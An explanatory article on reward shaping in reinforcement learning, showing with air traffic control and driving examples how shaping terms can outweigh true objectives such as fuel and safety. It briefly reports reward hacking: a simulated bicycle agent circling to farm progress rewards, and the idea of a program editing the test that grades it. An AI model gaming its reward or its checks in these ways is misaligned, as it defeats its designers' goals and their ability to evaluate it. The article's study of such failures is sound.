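# Reward shaping and drift from operational objectives such as fuel use and workload

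## Rewards, shaping terms and operational measures

Reward shaping is a technique in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical score. When the result designers care about occurs too rarely for the program to learn from, they add smaller scores along the way, such as for staying near a route or approaching a target. These additions often speed up learning, but they also change the task, and over many decisions their total can exceed the score for the result itself. A program trained this way to direct aircraft may keep them near the middle of the airway but make them burn more fuel, or issue more instructions, than its operator would accept.

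### One aircraft on one route

Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, trained programs to direct simulated Boeing 757s through an invented sector, a block of airspace about 120 nautical miles across. Each aircraft follows a route between named points, called fixes, along an airway 20 miles wide. The steering experiments put two aircraft in the sector at once, but most of the terms can be explained with one.

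The agent is the program that issues instructions. Every six seconds, the interval between radar updates in the UK, it receives the state, which is a few numbers describing the situation. For one aircraft, these are the turn needed to point at the next fix, the turn needed to point at the fix after that, the distance from the centreline of the route, and the time since the last instruction. The agent then picks one of three actions: do nothing, turn the aircraft left 10 degrees, or turn it right 10 degrees. The policy is the rule that maps states to actions. Here it is a small neural network, and learning means adjusting that network. An episode is one complete attempt, here 300 steps (thirty minutes of flight).

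After each action the simulator returns a reward, a single number that may be negative. The return is the sum of these numbers over the episode, usually discounted:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future. Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives two reasons for using it. It keeps the sum of rewards finite in tasks that never end, and it favours reaching a goal sooner. At $\gamma = 0.99$, for example, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it is fifteen steps away and 0.84 if it is seventeen. One can also read $1 - \gamma$ as the chance that the task ends at the next step, which gives an expected length of about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, called the effective horizon.

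The aircraft experiments used a discount factor of 0.99, so the effective horizon was 100 steps, or ten minutes of a thirty-minute flight. Rewards beyond the horizon still count, but less. A reward 100 steps ahead keeps about 37% of its value. When the aircraft enters the airspace, the bonus for leaving it correctly is roughly 300 steps ahead and keeps about 5%.

The designer's goals influence the learning algorithm only through the return. If no reward depends on fuel, two flights that differ only in the fuel they burn have the same return, so training favors neither.

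### Why a rare reward teaches slowly

Suppose the designer used a sparse reward, giving 1 for leaving at the correct exit fix and 0 for everything else. An untrained policy chooses actions more or less at random, so the aircraft turns on about two steps out of three, left as often as right, and wanders. Nearly every attempt gets 0. Learning algorithms compare attempts and make the actions in the better ones more likely, but when every attempt gets 0, there are no better ones to learn from.

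Carvell and colleagues trained their basic steering policies for 2 million steps, or about 6,700 full-length episodes. If random flying found the exit once in 10,000 attempts (an invented but plausible figure), an agent with a purely sparse reward would have about an even chance of finishing training without a single success.

Even a success would teach the agent a limited amount, because a single number at the end covers 300 decisions and doesn't show which turns mattered. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes this problem from that of rare rewards. A reward can be delayed, arriving long after the actions that earned it, and it can be coarse, scoring the attempt as a whole rather than its individual steps.

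A dense shaping term eases both problems. The one for the aircraft depends on $d$, the distance from the centreline in nautical miles:

$$r_c = e^{-(d/6)^2} - 1$$

The penalty per step is zero on the line, 0.11 two miles off, 0.63 six miles off, and 0.94 at the edge of the airway, ten miles off. With this penalty, a failed flight that held the route for ten minutes before wandering away scores better than one that left it immediately, so the algorithm has a difference to learn from in the first few episodes. The feedback also arrives soon after the turn that caused it. Another common choice is to reward the agent whenever its distance to the goal has fallen, as *An Autonomous Free Airspace En-route Controller using Deep Reinforcement Learning Techniques* (2020) describes.

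There is little doubt that reward shaping can work. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) counts the programs that learned Dota 2, a complex team video game, among the successes of shaping. In Bahrpeyma's notation, the agent trains on $R + F$, the task reward plus the shaping term, while its designer still judges it by $R$ alone. This raises the questions of whether the best policy for $R + F$ is also the best for $R$, and whether $R + F$ is easier to learn. Theorists have answered the first question for particular forms of $F$, of which potential-based shaping is the best known. They have only scattered results on the second, each tied to a particular construction, so a designer who expects faster learning is relying mostly on experience with similar systems.

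*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) points out that a shaping term may speed up learning while changing how the reward ranks policies. A designer who sees the learning curve rise sooner has no reason to suspect that the best behaviour the agent can now reach is worse than before.

### Three things that are easy to run together

The true reward measures only the outcomes the operator wants, with their correct relative weights. The weights are the hardest part to specify. If fuel, delay and workload all matter, the true reward has to include how many kilograms of fuel a minute of delay is worth, and most operators have never written down such a number.

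A shaping term guides learning but does not itself measure a desired outcome. For example, a small value of $d$ does not in itself benefit the aircraft's operator.

Operational metrics are the quantities by which people judge the system once it is running, such as fuel burned, minutes late, instructions issued and flights delivered to the right exit. Each is measured in its own units, undiscounted and unweighted. A system can therefore improve on one metric and get worse on another, and judging whether the trade was worthwhile requires the true reward. Metrics are useful as an outside check because they are usually much easier to define than a reward that an agent can learn from. *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (2024) builds on this separation, using a shaped reward for training and a sparser task objective for judging the result.

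The number of instructions shows why designers need to record the metric separately from the reward. Each instruction takes some of the pilot's and controller's attention and some time on a shared radio frequency, so good controllers issue few. When Carvell and colleagues trained a policy with the centreline term and end-of-flight bonuses, but no penalty for instructions, it issued an average of 113 per episode for two aircraft. Many were left and right corrections to follow the centreline. A penalty for issuing an instruction too soon after the last one brought the average down to 14.5. These are averages over 100 simulated episodes in a simple sector, and the first policy's problem was more that the reward omitted an outcome than that a shaping term outweighed one. But because nothing in that reward counted against the extra instructions, they had to be counted separately.

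### Where the boundary is disputed

A fuel penalty measures an outcome, whereas a penalty for leaving the centreline usually reflects a view of how to fly. All but a few terms are this easy to classify.

The centreline term is a mixed case. Its designers say that small deviations are acceptable and that they wanted to strongly discourage excursions towards the edge of the sector, which is a safety matter. In an airway twenty miles wide, the term is therefore a proxy for safety, which the operator cares about, when an aircraft is ten miles from the centreline, but at two miles it mostly reflects its designers' preference for the centreline. An aircraft that cuts the corner between two legs of its route flies a shorter distance but is still penalised for every step it spends off the line.

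The penalty on frequent instructions is mixed in another way, because it targets a true outcome, workload, but measures it oddly. The penalty is largest just after an instruction and fades to zero over ten steps, so several instructions in quick succession incur a smaller total penalty than the same number spread out. On the radio, each instruction adds to workload however close together they come. The trained policy accordingly produced bursts, including one turn made of seven separate 10-degree instructions. The designers made use of these bursts by merging them into single commands afterwards.

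One way to sort the doubtful terms is to keep asking why each one matters. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, do this for a car journey and find that "avoid tolls" and "take fuel efficient routes" are both ways to minimise cost. By that standard even saving fuel is a means to something else, but fuel use is closely tied to cost and can be measured directly. Staying near a centreline is a less direct measure. It matters because it keeps aircraft away from other traffic or the edge of the airspace, and a designer could penalise proximity to either directly. Shi and Knox say that shaping terms tend to bring human ideas of how to do a task into a reward that should describe its results.

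Wanted outcomes can also crowd each other out. A heavy fuel penalty, for example, can make every flight late. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* gives what seems to be the right reason for treating shaping differently. Giving up some of one wanted outcome for more of another can leave the operator better off overall, and will if the weights are correct. Burning more fuel to hold a tidier position on the airway does not benefit the operator. Deciding which terms are shaping still takes judgement, and the same paper found two published designs with attributes that were only arguably shaping.

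### Dominance, drift and myopic reward design

Dominance occurs when a shaping term, summed over the episode, determines which policy has the highest return. A term that looks negligible at each step can therefore dominate a long episode. Dominance does no harm if the policy favoured by the shaping term is also the best one under the true reward, but the designer cannot assume this.

Drift occurs when the shaped return rises during training while the operational metric stalls or worsens. If the shaped return is flat too, the agent is failing to learn, which has a different cause. A designer can often work out dominance on paper before training starts, but can detect drift only by plotting the metric next to the return.

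Myopic reward design means scoring each state or action by how good it looks at that moment, without working out what the scores add up to. A typical example is giving a reward at every step for being near the route, because being near the route is good. Myopic design is a common source of dominance, and designers fall into it easily because each term looks sensible on its own.

Myopic reward design differs from a low discount factor, although both are called "myopic". Murphy calls an agent completely myopic when $\gamma = 0$, and illustrates this with a row of squares that has a reward of 1 at one end. With $\gamma = 0$, only the move from the last square into the goal has any value, and all moves from the other squares look equally worthless to the agent. Raising $\gamma$ fixes this. In myopic reward design, the person who wrote the reward failed to consider how small rewards add up over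 time. Raising $\gamma$ may well make that problem worse, because an agent with a longer horizon gives more weight to the long stream of small rewards.

Drift is closely related to reward hacking, in which an agent maximises its reward but the result is not what the designer wanted. The classic example involves shaping. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and rewarded it for progress, with no penalty for moving away again. As Bahrpeyma retells it, the agent learned to ride in circles, collecting the progress reward on the part of each lap that approached the goal.

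Drift can occur even when the sensors work, the simulator is sound and the agent correctly optimises the reward the designer wrote. Unlike some reward hacking, it requires no bug or cheating, such as a program editing the test that grades it. *Action Guidance* (2020), which deals with real-time strategy games, describes the difficulty of making the shaping strong enough to lead the agent to the sparse reward but weak enough that the agent does not settle for the shaping alone. Once that balance is wrong, longer training or a stronger algorithm does not help, since either one brings the agent closer to the best policy for the wrong total reward.

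## Writing down the objective before adding shaping

The designer therefore has to decide what the reward measures before training starts. In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox recommends first writing a true reward without shaping, then adding any shaping as a separate function. Keeping the two functions separate lets the designer record both returns during training and give each its own discount factor. Knox says that in practice most reinforcement learning problems have a single reward function with the shaping already mixed in.

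### Outcomes, not methods

The standard textbooks, Russell and Norvig's on artificial intelligence and Sutton and Barto's on reinforcement learning, give nearly the same advice, which is to reward what you want achieved rather than how you think the agent should behave. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, by Knox and four colleagues, shortens this to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them", and says that exceptions need a careful justification. Sutton and Barto suggest putting the designer's knowledge of good behaviour into the agent's initial policy or initial value estimates (guesses at the return from each state). Experience can correct a poor starting guess, but a reward term remains part of the reward throughout training.

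An example in Knox's slides shows how a small change to the reward can change the objective. An agent on a grid should reach a goal square in as few moves as possible. A reward of −1 per move matches this objective, because the return is then the negative of the number of moves. If the designer instead gives +1 for each move towards the goal and 0 for any other, the return counts moves towards the goal, and without discounting the agent can collect reward forever by stepping away and back. Giving 0 for a move towards the goal and −1 for any other stops the looping, but the reward still depends on the designer's belief about which moves lead to the goal. If someone moves the goal, or the designer misjudged a route, the agent learns the wrong path.

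The deeper reason for the rule is that an operator can benefit from trading one wanted outcome for another, but not from trading one for a gain on a shaping term. Suppose an airline values a minute of delay at 50 kg of fuel, and the true return is measured in kilograms of fuel. A policy that burns 300 kg more to arrive ten minutes sooner raises the true return by 200, because the time saved is worth 500. Now add a centreline shaping term worth up to 400 over the flight. A policy that burns 300 kg more to earn the full 400, and arrives no earlier, raises the shaped return by 100 but lowers the true return by 300.

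The first kind of trade is safe only if the weights are correct. Knox and colleagues give the example of a fuel penalty that might discourage a car from accelerating out of the way of a collision. A correctly weighted penalty would hardly ever do this, because a collision is so much worse than the extra fuel use. A centreline term has no correct weight because it does not represent an outcome. The designer can only make the weight small enough to do little harm.

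### From stated aims to things one can measure

In August 2026, Shi and Knox turned the rule into a three-step procedure for people who are not reinforcement learning experts. In the first step, the designer starts from a task described in ordinary language and lists every objective that comes to mind. The designer asks "why does it matter?" of each one, as described earlier, until the remaining objectives are wanted for their own sake, or nearly so. The designer then finds one or more outcome variables for each of these fundamental objectives. Outcome variables are quantities that a simulator or a vehicle can record, such as trip duration in seconds or trip cost in dollars.

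For the aircraft in the previous section, the list might consist of kilograms of fuel, minutes of delay, instructions issued and breaches of the minimum distance between aircraft.

When an objective has no direct measure, Shi and Knox suggest splitting it into more concrete parts. If a quantity isn't observable in training, they substitute one of its causes. If an agent could game a measure, they add others, so that gaming all of them at once would require something close to the real objective. This process can still produce an unreliable proxy. Their example table pairs "minimize collisions" with peak acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), but a car that avoids a pedestrian by braking hard scores badly on both. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, noticed the same conflict in two published driving rewards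 that penalised hard braking to improve comfort.

A measure can also be accurate without being proportional to what the designer values. Knox and colleagues tried to write a progress term for a driverless taxi and first considered the fraction of the route completed. On average, this term gives the same score to a policy that always stops halfway and one that completes half its trips and declines to start the rest, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second service. They wanted to measure the value to the passenger of being at the drop-off point, which depends on what the passenger was going to do there. A trip to a pharmacy, for example, could be for urgent medicine or a snack. A car will rarely have this information, but a rough estimate may still be better than the fraction of the route.

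They had similar trouble measuring passenger comfort. Ratings after each ride rely on self-report and annoy people, so they considered recording whether the passenger books again. They also point out that pedestrians, residents and regulators are stakeholders too, and that the right weights may differ by region. Choosing whose outcomes to include is a separate decision from choosing how to measure them.

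### Choosing a cheap set of variables

The first step usually produces too many variables for a reward. Some are expensive to measure, and many overlap. In the second step, Shi and Knox draw the variables as a causal graph without loops, with an arrow from each cause to each of its effects. They also give each variable a cost. The designer marks the variables that the reward must account for. A set covers a variable if it contains that variable or covers all of its direct causes. The task is to find the lowest-cost set that covers every marked variable.

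In a small invented example, distance flown and cruising speed each affect both fuel burned and delay. Distance, speed and delay each take 1 unit of effort to measure, and fuel takes 4 because it needs a detailed engine model. The designer marks fuel and delay. Measuring them directly takes 5 units. Measuring distance and speed takes 2 and, by the definition, covers both.

To solve larger cases, Shi and Knox treat the graph as a network of pipes. Flow enters at the variables that have no causes, passes through each variable up to a capacity equal to its cost, and drains at the marked ones. They prove that a set of variables covers the marked ones exactly when it blocks every path from an entry to a drain. Finding the lowest-cost cover is therefore the same as finding the lowest-cost cut of the network, which standard algorithms do quickly even on large graphs.

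The proof is sound, but it concerns only the arrows in the diagram. Distance and speed cause fuel burn, but a weighted sum of the two may not reproduce it. Fuel per mile is lowest at a moderate speed and rises on either side, which no single weight on speed can express. Shi and Knox assume a linear reward and expect the choice of variables to account for any curvature, so the designer would have to add a suitable function of speed. Wind also changes fuel burn, and if the designer left it out of the diagram, the easily measured variables cover less than they seem to. This step also conflicts somewhat with the rule, because it can replace an outcome with its causes, and rewarding causes is close to rewarding methods. Measuring fuel directly seems safer where the operator can do so at a reasonable cost.

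When costs or causes are uncertain, they offer a looser version of the procedure. The designer starts from a proposed set of variables and replaces expensive ones with cheaper ancestors until the total fits a budget. If the agent still gets too little signal to learn from, the designer adds shaping terms with the remaining budget. Because this step allows shaping again, a designer who wants to keep it separate from the true reward has to label it.

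### Setting weights by asking which flight is better

The third step fits the weights. With outcomes $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for a whole episode, the true return is

$$G = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_n x_n$$

Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change any preference, so only their ratios matter. The program generates two hypothetical episodes, the user picks the better one, and the program discards every set of weights inconsistent with that choice.

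With fuel $F$ in kilograms and delay $D$ in minutes, $G = -w_F F - w_D D$, and the only unknown is the ratio $k = w_D / w_F$, the kilograms of fuel that a minute of delay is worth. Say the airline is sure that $k$ lies between 0 and 80. The program describes two flights. Flight A burns 3,000 kg and arrives ten minutes late, and flight B burns 3,400 kg and arrives on time. If the operator picks B, then

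$$-3400\,w_F \;\ge\; -3000\,w_F - 10\,w_D \quad\Longrightarrow\quad k \ge 40$$

The first answer rules out half the range of $k$. On a plot with axes $w_F$ and $w_D$, it corresponds to a straight line through the origin, with every point on one side excluded. The next question tests the midpoint of the remaining range: would the operator burn 600 kg more to save ten minutes? A "no" gives $k \le 60$. Each further answer halves the interval, so after seven answers in total it is about 0.6 kg per minute wide.

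With three or more outcomes, the region has several dimensions, and the program has to choose a cut that removes a good share of it whatever the answer is. Shi and Knox take two existing methods for this from convex optimisation. Both need on the order of $n \log \kappa$ questions, where $n$ is the number of outcomes and $\kappa$ grows with the precision the designer demands. Doubling the precision therefore adds a number of questions roughly proportional to $n$, which is manageable in an interview about a handful of outcomes.

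Because the program makes up the episodes, it can use round, realistic figures and skip any question that earlier answers already settle, so the answers cannot contradict one another. Shi and Knox count this as an advantage, but it can also hide mistakes. If the operator misreads the first question and picks A, the program rules out every $k$ of 40 or more, and all later answers will be consistent with the mistake. A designer could guard against this by repeating a few early questions at the end, though this would make the process less efficient.

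A linear objective applies the per-minute weight derived from questions about ten-minute delays to delays of every length. But an hour's delay that makes passengers miss their connections may be far worse than six ten-minute delays. Knox and colleagues had already given an example that no weighted sum captures properly, in which a drive succeeds only if the car arrives without hitting anything.

The paper proves that the minimum cover equals the minimum cut, and it takes its bound on the number of questions from the earlier methods. It reports no experiments in which people answer the questions or in which an agent trains on the resulting reward. It also assumes that someone can supply the causal graph. For now it is a well-specified proposal, and the interview about weights looks like the easiest part to adopt on its own.

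Another way to get weights is to express every outcome in money. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* suggests estimating what people would pay for each outcome and adding up the amounts. This works even for small changes in the risk of death, for which governments already use a value of statistical life. The US Department of Transportation set that value at $11.6 million for 2020.

### What nineteen driving papers did

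The same paper contains the best-known survey of how researchers design rewards in practice. Knox and colleagues first circulated the paper in 2021 and published it in *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023. They collected 19 papers from 2017 to 2020 that used reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, including every one they could find at the leading robotics and machine learning venues. They arbitrarily chose ten for close study and wrote to the researchers for missing details. The survey describes past practice, and it covers simulators and small tasks more than cars on roads.

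Thirteen of the 19 clearly used shaping, two arguably did, and four did not. The shaping terms rewarded staying near the lane centre, overtaking, steering straight and keeping away from other cars, or penalised changing lanes. Each of these can encourage the wrong behaviour in some situations. For example, a penalty on lane changes discourages a car from moving away from someone driving erratically.

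Eight of the 13 were among the ten papers under close study. None separated its shaping from its true reward or discussed whether the shaping left the best policy unchanged. Only two acknowledged using shaping, and only one, on a car-racing game, described the harm: "the car will always try to remain in the track center", which kept it off the fastest line. Most of the eight compared their trained policies by other measures and did not report the return, so a reader who saw frequent collisions could not tell whether the agent had failed to maximise the reward or had collided while maximising it.

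The survey then compared two imaginary trips. In one, the car drives perfectly until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking place. Anyone would choose the second, but seven of the nine rewards that allowed the comparison gave the crash the higher return. The tenth reward was for a task in which collisions were impossible.

The reward that came with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, shows how this happens. It gave 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained, and it deducted 2 for swerving fully out of the lane and 0.00002 for a collision that wrecks the car. On a one-kilometre route, the crashing car gets 500 points for distance and 3 for speed and loses just over 2, for a total of about 501. The parked car gets 0. Raising the crash penalty to 600 would put the parked car ahead on this route but not on a two-kilometre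 one, where the crashing car collects 1,000 points before the impact.

### How much risk a reward accepts

A reward can rank outcomes correctly and still favour the wrong behaviour, because the outcome of driving is uncertain. Knox gives the example of a reward that assigns 10 to a successful trip, 0 to staying parked and −50 to a crash. The ranking is correct, but a car that succeeds on nine trips in ten and crashes on the tenth has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so an agent maximising this reward would drive rather than stay parked.

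The indifference point is the success rate at which driving and staying parked have equal expected returns. Writing $p$ for that rate,

$$G_{\text{idle}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{G_{\text{idle}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{success}} - G_{\text{idle}}}$$

The ratio on the left is the number of successful trips per crash. Each crash also involves half a trip, so the distance per collision is the ratio plus one half, times the length of a trip. Knox and colleagues use example returns of −10 for a crash, −5 for idling and 10 for success. The ratio is then 5/15, so $p$ is 0.25, and on a one-kilometre route driving has a higher expected return than idling as long as the car covers more than 0.83 km per collision.

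One of the two rewards that passed the ordering test came from a 2018 paper on crossing intersections. It gave −0.01 per step of 0.2 seconds, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assumed a crossing of about 20 metres that takes four seconds:

| Trip | Calculation | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 20 steps × −0.01, plus 1 | 0.8 |
| Idle until the 20-second limit | 100 steps × −0.01 | −1 |
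| Crash halfway | 10 steps × −0.01, minus 10 | −10.1 |

The ratio is 9.1/1.8, or about five successful crossings per crash, and the acceptable distance is 0.11 km per collision. The same paper allowed 60 seconds when something blocked the car's view. With that limit, the penalty of 0.01 points per step, meant only to discourage dawdling, adds up to 3 points for a car that idles. The ratio then falls below two, and the acceptable distance drops by more than half, to about 0.05 km per collision.

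As a benchmark, Knox and colleagues estimated the collision rate of drunk US drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying that age group's rate by 37, an estimate of how much alcohol above the legal limit raises the risk. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would permit a collision about every kilometre, roughly 2,000 times the benchmark rate.

These figures are rough. The authors had to guess several route lengths and speeds, and they left out discounting, although nearly all the papers trained with it. One of the nine tasks was the racing game, where safety on real roads is irrelevant. The human figures also average over all kinds of road, while a crossing task covers only the dangerous part. But these adjustments would have to add up to a factor of thousands to change the verdict, and it's hard to see how they could.

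### The objection that heavy penalties teach the car to stay parked

Solving the formula for the penalty shows how large it must be to meet a given standard. For the intersection reward to require about 2,000 km per collision, roughly the drunk teenager's record, the crash penalty would have to be around 180,000 instead of 10. An untrained agent crashes constantly, so with a penalty that large it first learns that staying parked, at a return of −1, is far better than any driving it can manage, and it may never move again. On this view, the low penalties in the published rewards made learning possible.

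Knox and colleagues accept that this happens, and note that the agent is right, since its current driving is too dangerous. They object to solving the problem by lightening the penalty in the true reward. How light a penalty must be to permit practice depends on the agent's current skill, but the acceptable risk of a crash does not, so a penalty chosen for a beginner will be too light once the agent improves. They suggest starting from a policy that can already drive reasonably well, or treating the light penalty as openly temporary shaping. The penalty then rises to its true weight as the driving improves, so that the agent is maximising the true reward by the end of training.

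The argument seems right about where the leniency belongs. Whether an agent trained this way learns to drive is an empirical question, which the paper leaves to future work. Knox also warns that very large penalties cause a practical problem when rewards are clipped, meaning cut to a fixed range before learning. If a collision earns −1,000,000 and arriving earns +1, clipping to between −1 and 1 makes the two the same size.

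### Eight checks for a reward

The survey's tests are part of a list of eight that a designer can apply to any reward, mostly on paper. A reward that fails any of the first four is faulty. The last four give warnings that call for a closer look.

| Check | Sign of trouble | In the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | A term rewards a way of behaving, with no argument that the best policy stays the same | 13 of 19 used shaping; none of the 8 examined closely gave such an argument |
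| Preference order | People agree that one trip is better, but the other has the higher return | 7 of 9 scored a crash above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | The indifference point allows more risk than people accept | All 9 |
| Learnable loopholes | A bad habit of the trained agent raises its return | No blatant case; the racing car kept to the track centre |
| Missing outcomes | Something people care about appears nowhere in the reward | No count; passenger comfort is the authors' example |
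| Redundant outcomes | Two terms measure the same thing | No count; crash and repair penalties would both charge for damage to the car |
| Trial-and-error design | The designer adjusts the reward until the agent behaves | All 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits the reward, discount factor, step length or ending conditions | 9 of 10 |

To look for a loophole, the designer takes a recorded trip that contains the bad habit, edits it as little as possible to remove the habit, and computes the return for each version. If the original scores higher, the reward encourages the habit. This check requires a trained agent, but the preference and risk checks need only a few imagined trips and some arithmetic, so they are the most useful on the list for the effort they take.

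Abouelazm and colleagues looked for other ways to validate a driving reward and found only this list. They doubt that people can apply it by hand to realistic driving, where the number of possible loopholes is enormous, and would like software to generate critical situations automatically. Their objection is fair for loopholes but weaker for the crash-or-park comparison, which most of the surveyed rewards failed.

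### Whether practice has changed

Nobody seems to have repeated the survey's counts on newer papers, but later reviews suggest that researchers now quote the rule more often than they follow it.

Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) reviewed about 100 papers that used CARLA in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*. Penalties for collisions, terms for holding a target speed and penalties for straying from the lane centre were among the most common parts of a reward. Their table lists 38 papers with a term for lane deviation and only 26 with a reward for reaching the destination. Most papers also reported separate measures such as success rate or collision rate, so judging a policy by something other than its training reward is well established. But lane deviation is also used as an evaluation measure. If a team trains on lane deviation and then reports it,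 that measure reveals little about whether the term displaced anything more important.

Neither of that review's tables includes fuel or energy use. A year earlier, Abouelazm and colleagues found that driving rewards consistently left out fuel efficiency and other economic matters, and that most added their terms together, often without weights.

In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2025) also advise measuring outcomes. In their example of what goes wrong, a bonus for keeping to the lane centre, combined with safety terms, can leave a car following slow traffic indefinitely. They still conclude that shaping works and that designers will keep using it, while watching for side effects, until someone finds a better way to learn. Weighted sums remain the usual form of reward.

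They also describe CaRL, a recent driving system that moved in the other direction by dropping the long list of shaped terms and mainly rewarding route completion. Infractions end the episode or multiply the reward by a penalty factor. This avoids a problem with CARLA's original reward, which subtracted a fixed penalty from a growing sum of progress points. Li and colleagues report that the simpler reward made it easier to train on very large numbers of samples. Route completion is still a dense measure of progress, with the halfway problem described above, but it is much closer to an outcome than distance from the lane centre.

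## Calculating which term decides the return

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* compares a crashed car with a parked one using two imagined trips and some arithmetic. A designer can test whether a shaping term dominates in much the same way, by listing a few policies the agent might learn, estimating how long each one takes and what it does on the way, and adding up each term of the reward separately. The shaping term dominates if it changes which policy ranks first.

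### How small rewards add up

Suppose a shaping term adds $w$ to the reward at each of $T$ steps, and the episode ends with a terminal reward $B$. Without discounting, the shaping rewards total $wT$, which equals $B$ when $T = B/w$. For example, a shaping reward of 0.01 per step matches an arrival bonus of 10 after 1,000 steps.

With discounting, the shaping total is

$$S = w + \gamma w + \gamma^2 w + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} w$$

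Multiplying $S$ by $\gamma$ moves every term one place along, so subtracting $\gamma S$ from $S$ cancels everything except the first term and the one just past the end. That leaves $(1-\gamma)S = w - \gamma^T w$, and therefore

$$S = w\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \text{while the terminal reward is worth } \gamma^T B$$

As the episode gets longer, $S$ approaches $w/(1-\gamma)$, which is the reward per step multiplied by the effective horizon, and the discounted terminal reward shrinks towards zero.

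With $w = 0.01$, $B = 10$ and an episode of 300 steps, the undiscounted shaping rewards add up to 3, less than a third of the terminal reward. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the shaping rewards are worth 0.95 at the start of the episode, almost twice the terminal reward's 0.49, because most of them arrive earlier and are discounted less.

### Why the size of a term is not enough

A term's influence on the ranking of policies depends on how much its total differs between policies, not on how large that total is. For example, if every episode lasts exactly 300 steps and the designer adds 1 to the reward at every step, every policy's undiscounted return rises by 300. The ranking stays the same, with or without discounting.

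The constant does matter if the agent can influence when the episode ends. The centreline penalty from the air traffic experiments, $e^{-(d/6)^2} - 1$, is zero on the line. A designer who prefers positive numbers might drop the −1, which keeps the same preference for the centreline but adds 1 to the reward at every step. Suppose the episode ends when the aircraft leaves the airspace, and compare two flights that stay exactly on the line, one taking 250 steps and the other 300. With the −1, both score 0. Without it, they score 250 and 300, so the agent gains 50 points by taking longer.

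Experiments on a simulated humanoid robot suggest how a large term can do little harm. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) trained the robot to run at a commanded speed and turning rate, for which it could earn up to 15 points per step. One version added shaping terms for upright posture, body height and leg alignment, worth up to 11 points more. The agent maximised these terms very quickly, and the researchers think it prioritised them over the original reward. Yet its final return on the original reward was only slightly lower than that of agents trained without them. A robot can run and stay upright at the same time, so good and bad runners presumably both collected most of the 11 points. The researchers had also tuned the weights until the robot ran reasonably well, so the result does not show that any weight would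 have been harmless.

To turn this into a test, let $R_A$ and $R_B$ be the true returns of two policies, with A the better one, and let $N_A$ and $N_B$ be the number of steps on which each collects the shaping reward. If B collects it more often, B overtakes A once $w(N_B - N_A)$ exceeds $R_A - R_B$. The break-even weight is

$$w^* = \frac{R_A - R_B}{N_B - N_A}$$

The designer should therefore compare the shaping term with the difference between the two true returns, which may be far smaller than either return or than the terminal reward.

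### Two routes to the same exit

In an invented example, an aircraft can fly direct to its exit in 200 steps and burn 100 kg of fuel, or follow a reference track in 260 steps and burn 130 kg. The true reward is 10 for arriving, minus 0.05 per kilogram of fuel. The direct route earns 10 − 5 = 5.0 and the track earns 10 − 6.5 = 3.5, so the direct route is better by only 1.5.

The designer now adds 0.05 to the reward for each step spent near the track, to help the agent learn to navigate. The direct route passes near the track for 40 steps, and the other route stays near it for all 260. The table also includes two ways of using the whole 1,000-step limit.

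| Flight | Steps | Fuel | Steps near track | True return | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 200 | 100 kg | 40 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| Along the track | 260 | 130 kg | 260 | 3.5 | 16.5 |
| Loiter near the track, never arrive | 1,000 | 500 kg | 1,000 | −25 | 25 |
| Loiter near the track, arrive at the last step | 1,000 | 500 kg | 1,000 | −15 | 35 |

The shaping reverses the order of the two sensible routes. It adds 2 points to one and 13 to the other, and the difference of 11 far exceeds the 1.5-point penalty for the second route's extra fuel and time. The two routes tie at a weight of 1.5/220, or about 0.0068. The designer's weight of 0.05 is more than seven times that, although it is only 1/200 of the arrival reward.

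Raising the arrival reward from 10 to 1,000 would not change the difference between the two routes' returns, because both routes arrive and the reward cancels in the subtraction. A larger reward would put the direct route above the flight that never arrives, but the direct route would still score below the track and below the flight that loiters first and arrives at the end.

Loitering near the track until the step limit earns 50 points before fuel is deducted. The aircraft burns half a kilogram per step, for a penalty of 0.025, so at a weight of 0.05 each extra step near the track adds a net 0.025 to the return. Under the shaped reward, the best policy in the table is therefore to delay arrival as long as possible. The same is true at any weight above 0.025. Between 0.0068 and 0.025, the best policy is to fly along the track without delay, and below 0.0068 it is to fly direct.

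These thresholds hold only for the flights in the table. Another route might include a short detour that adds many steps near the track. If it took 10 more steps than the direct route, adding 0.25 to the fuel penalty, and spent 100 more steps near the track, it would have a higher return than the direct route at any weight above 0.0025. A break-even weight calculated from one alternative is therefore an upper limit on the safe weight.

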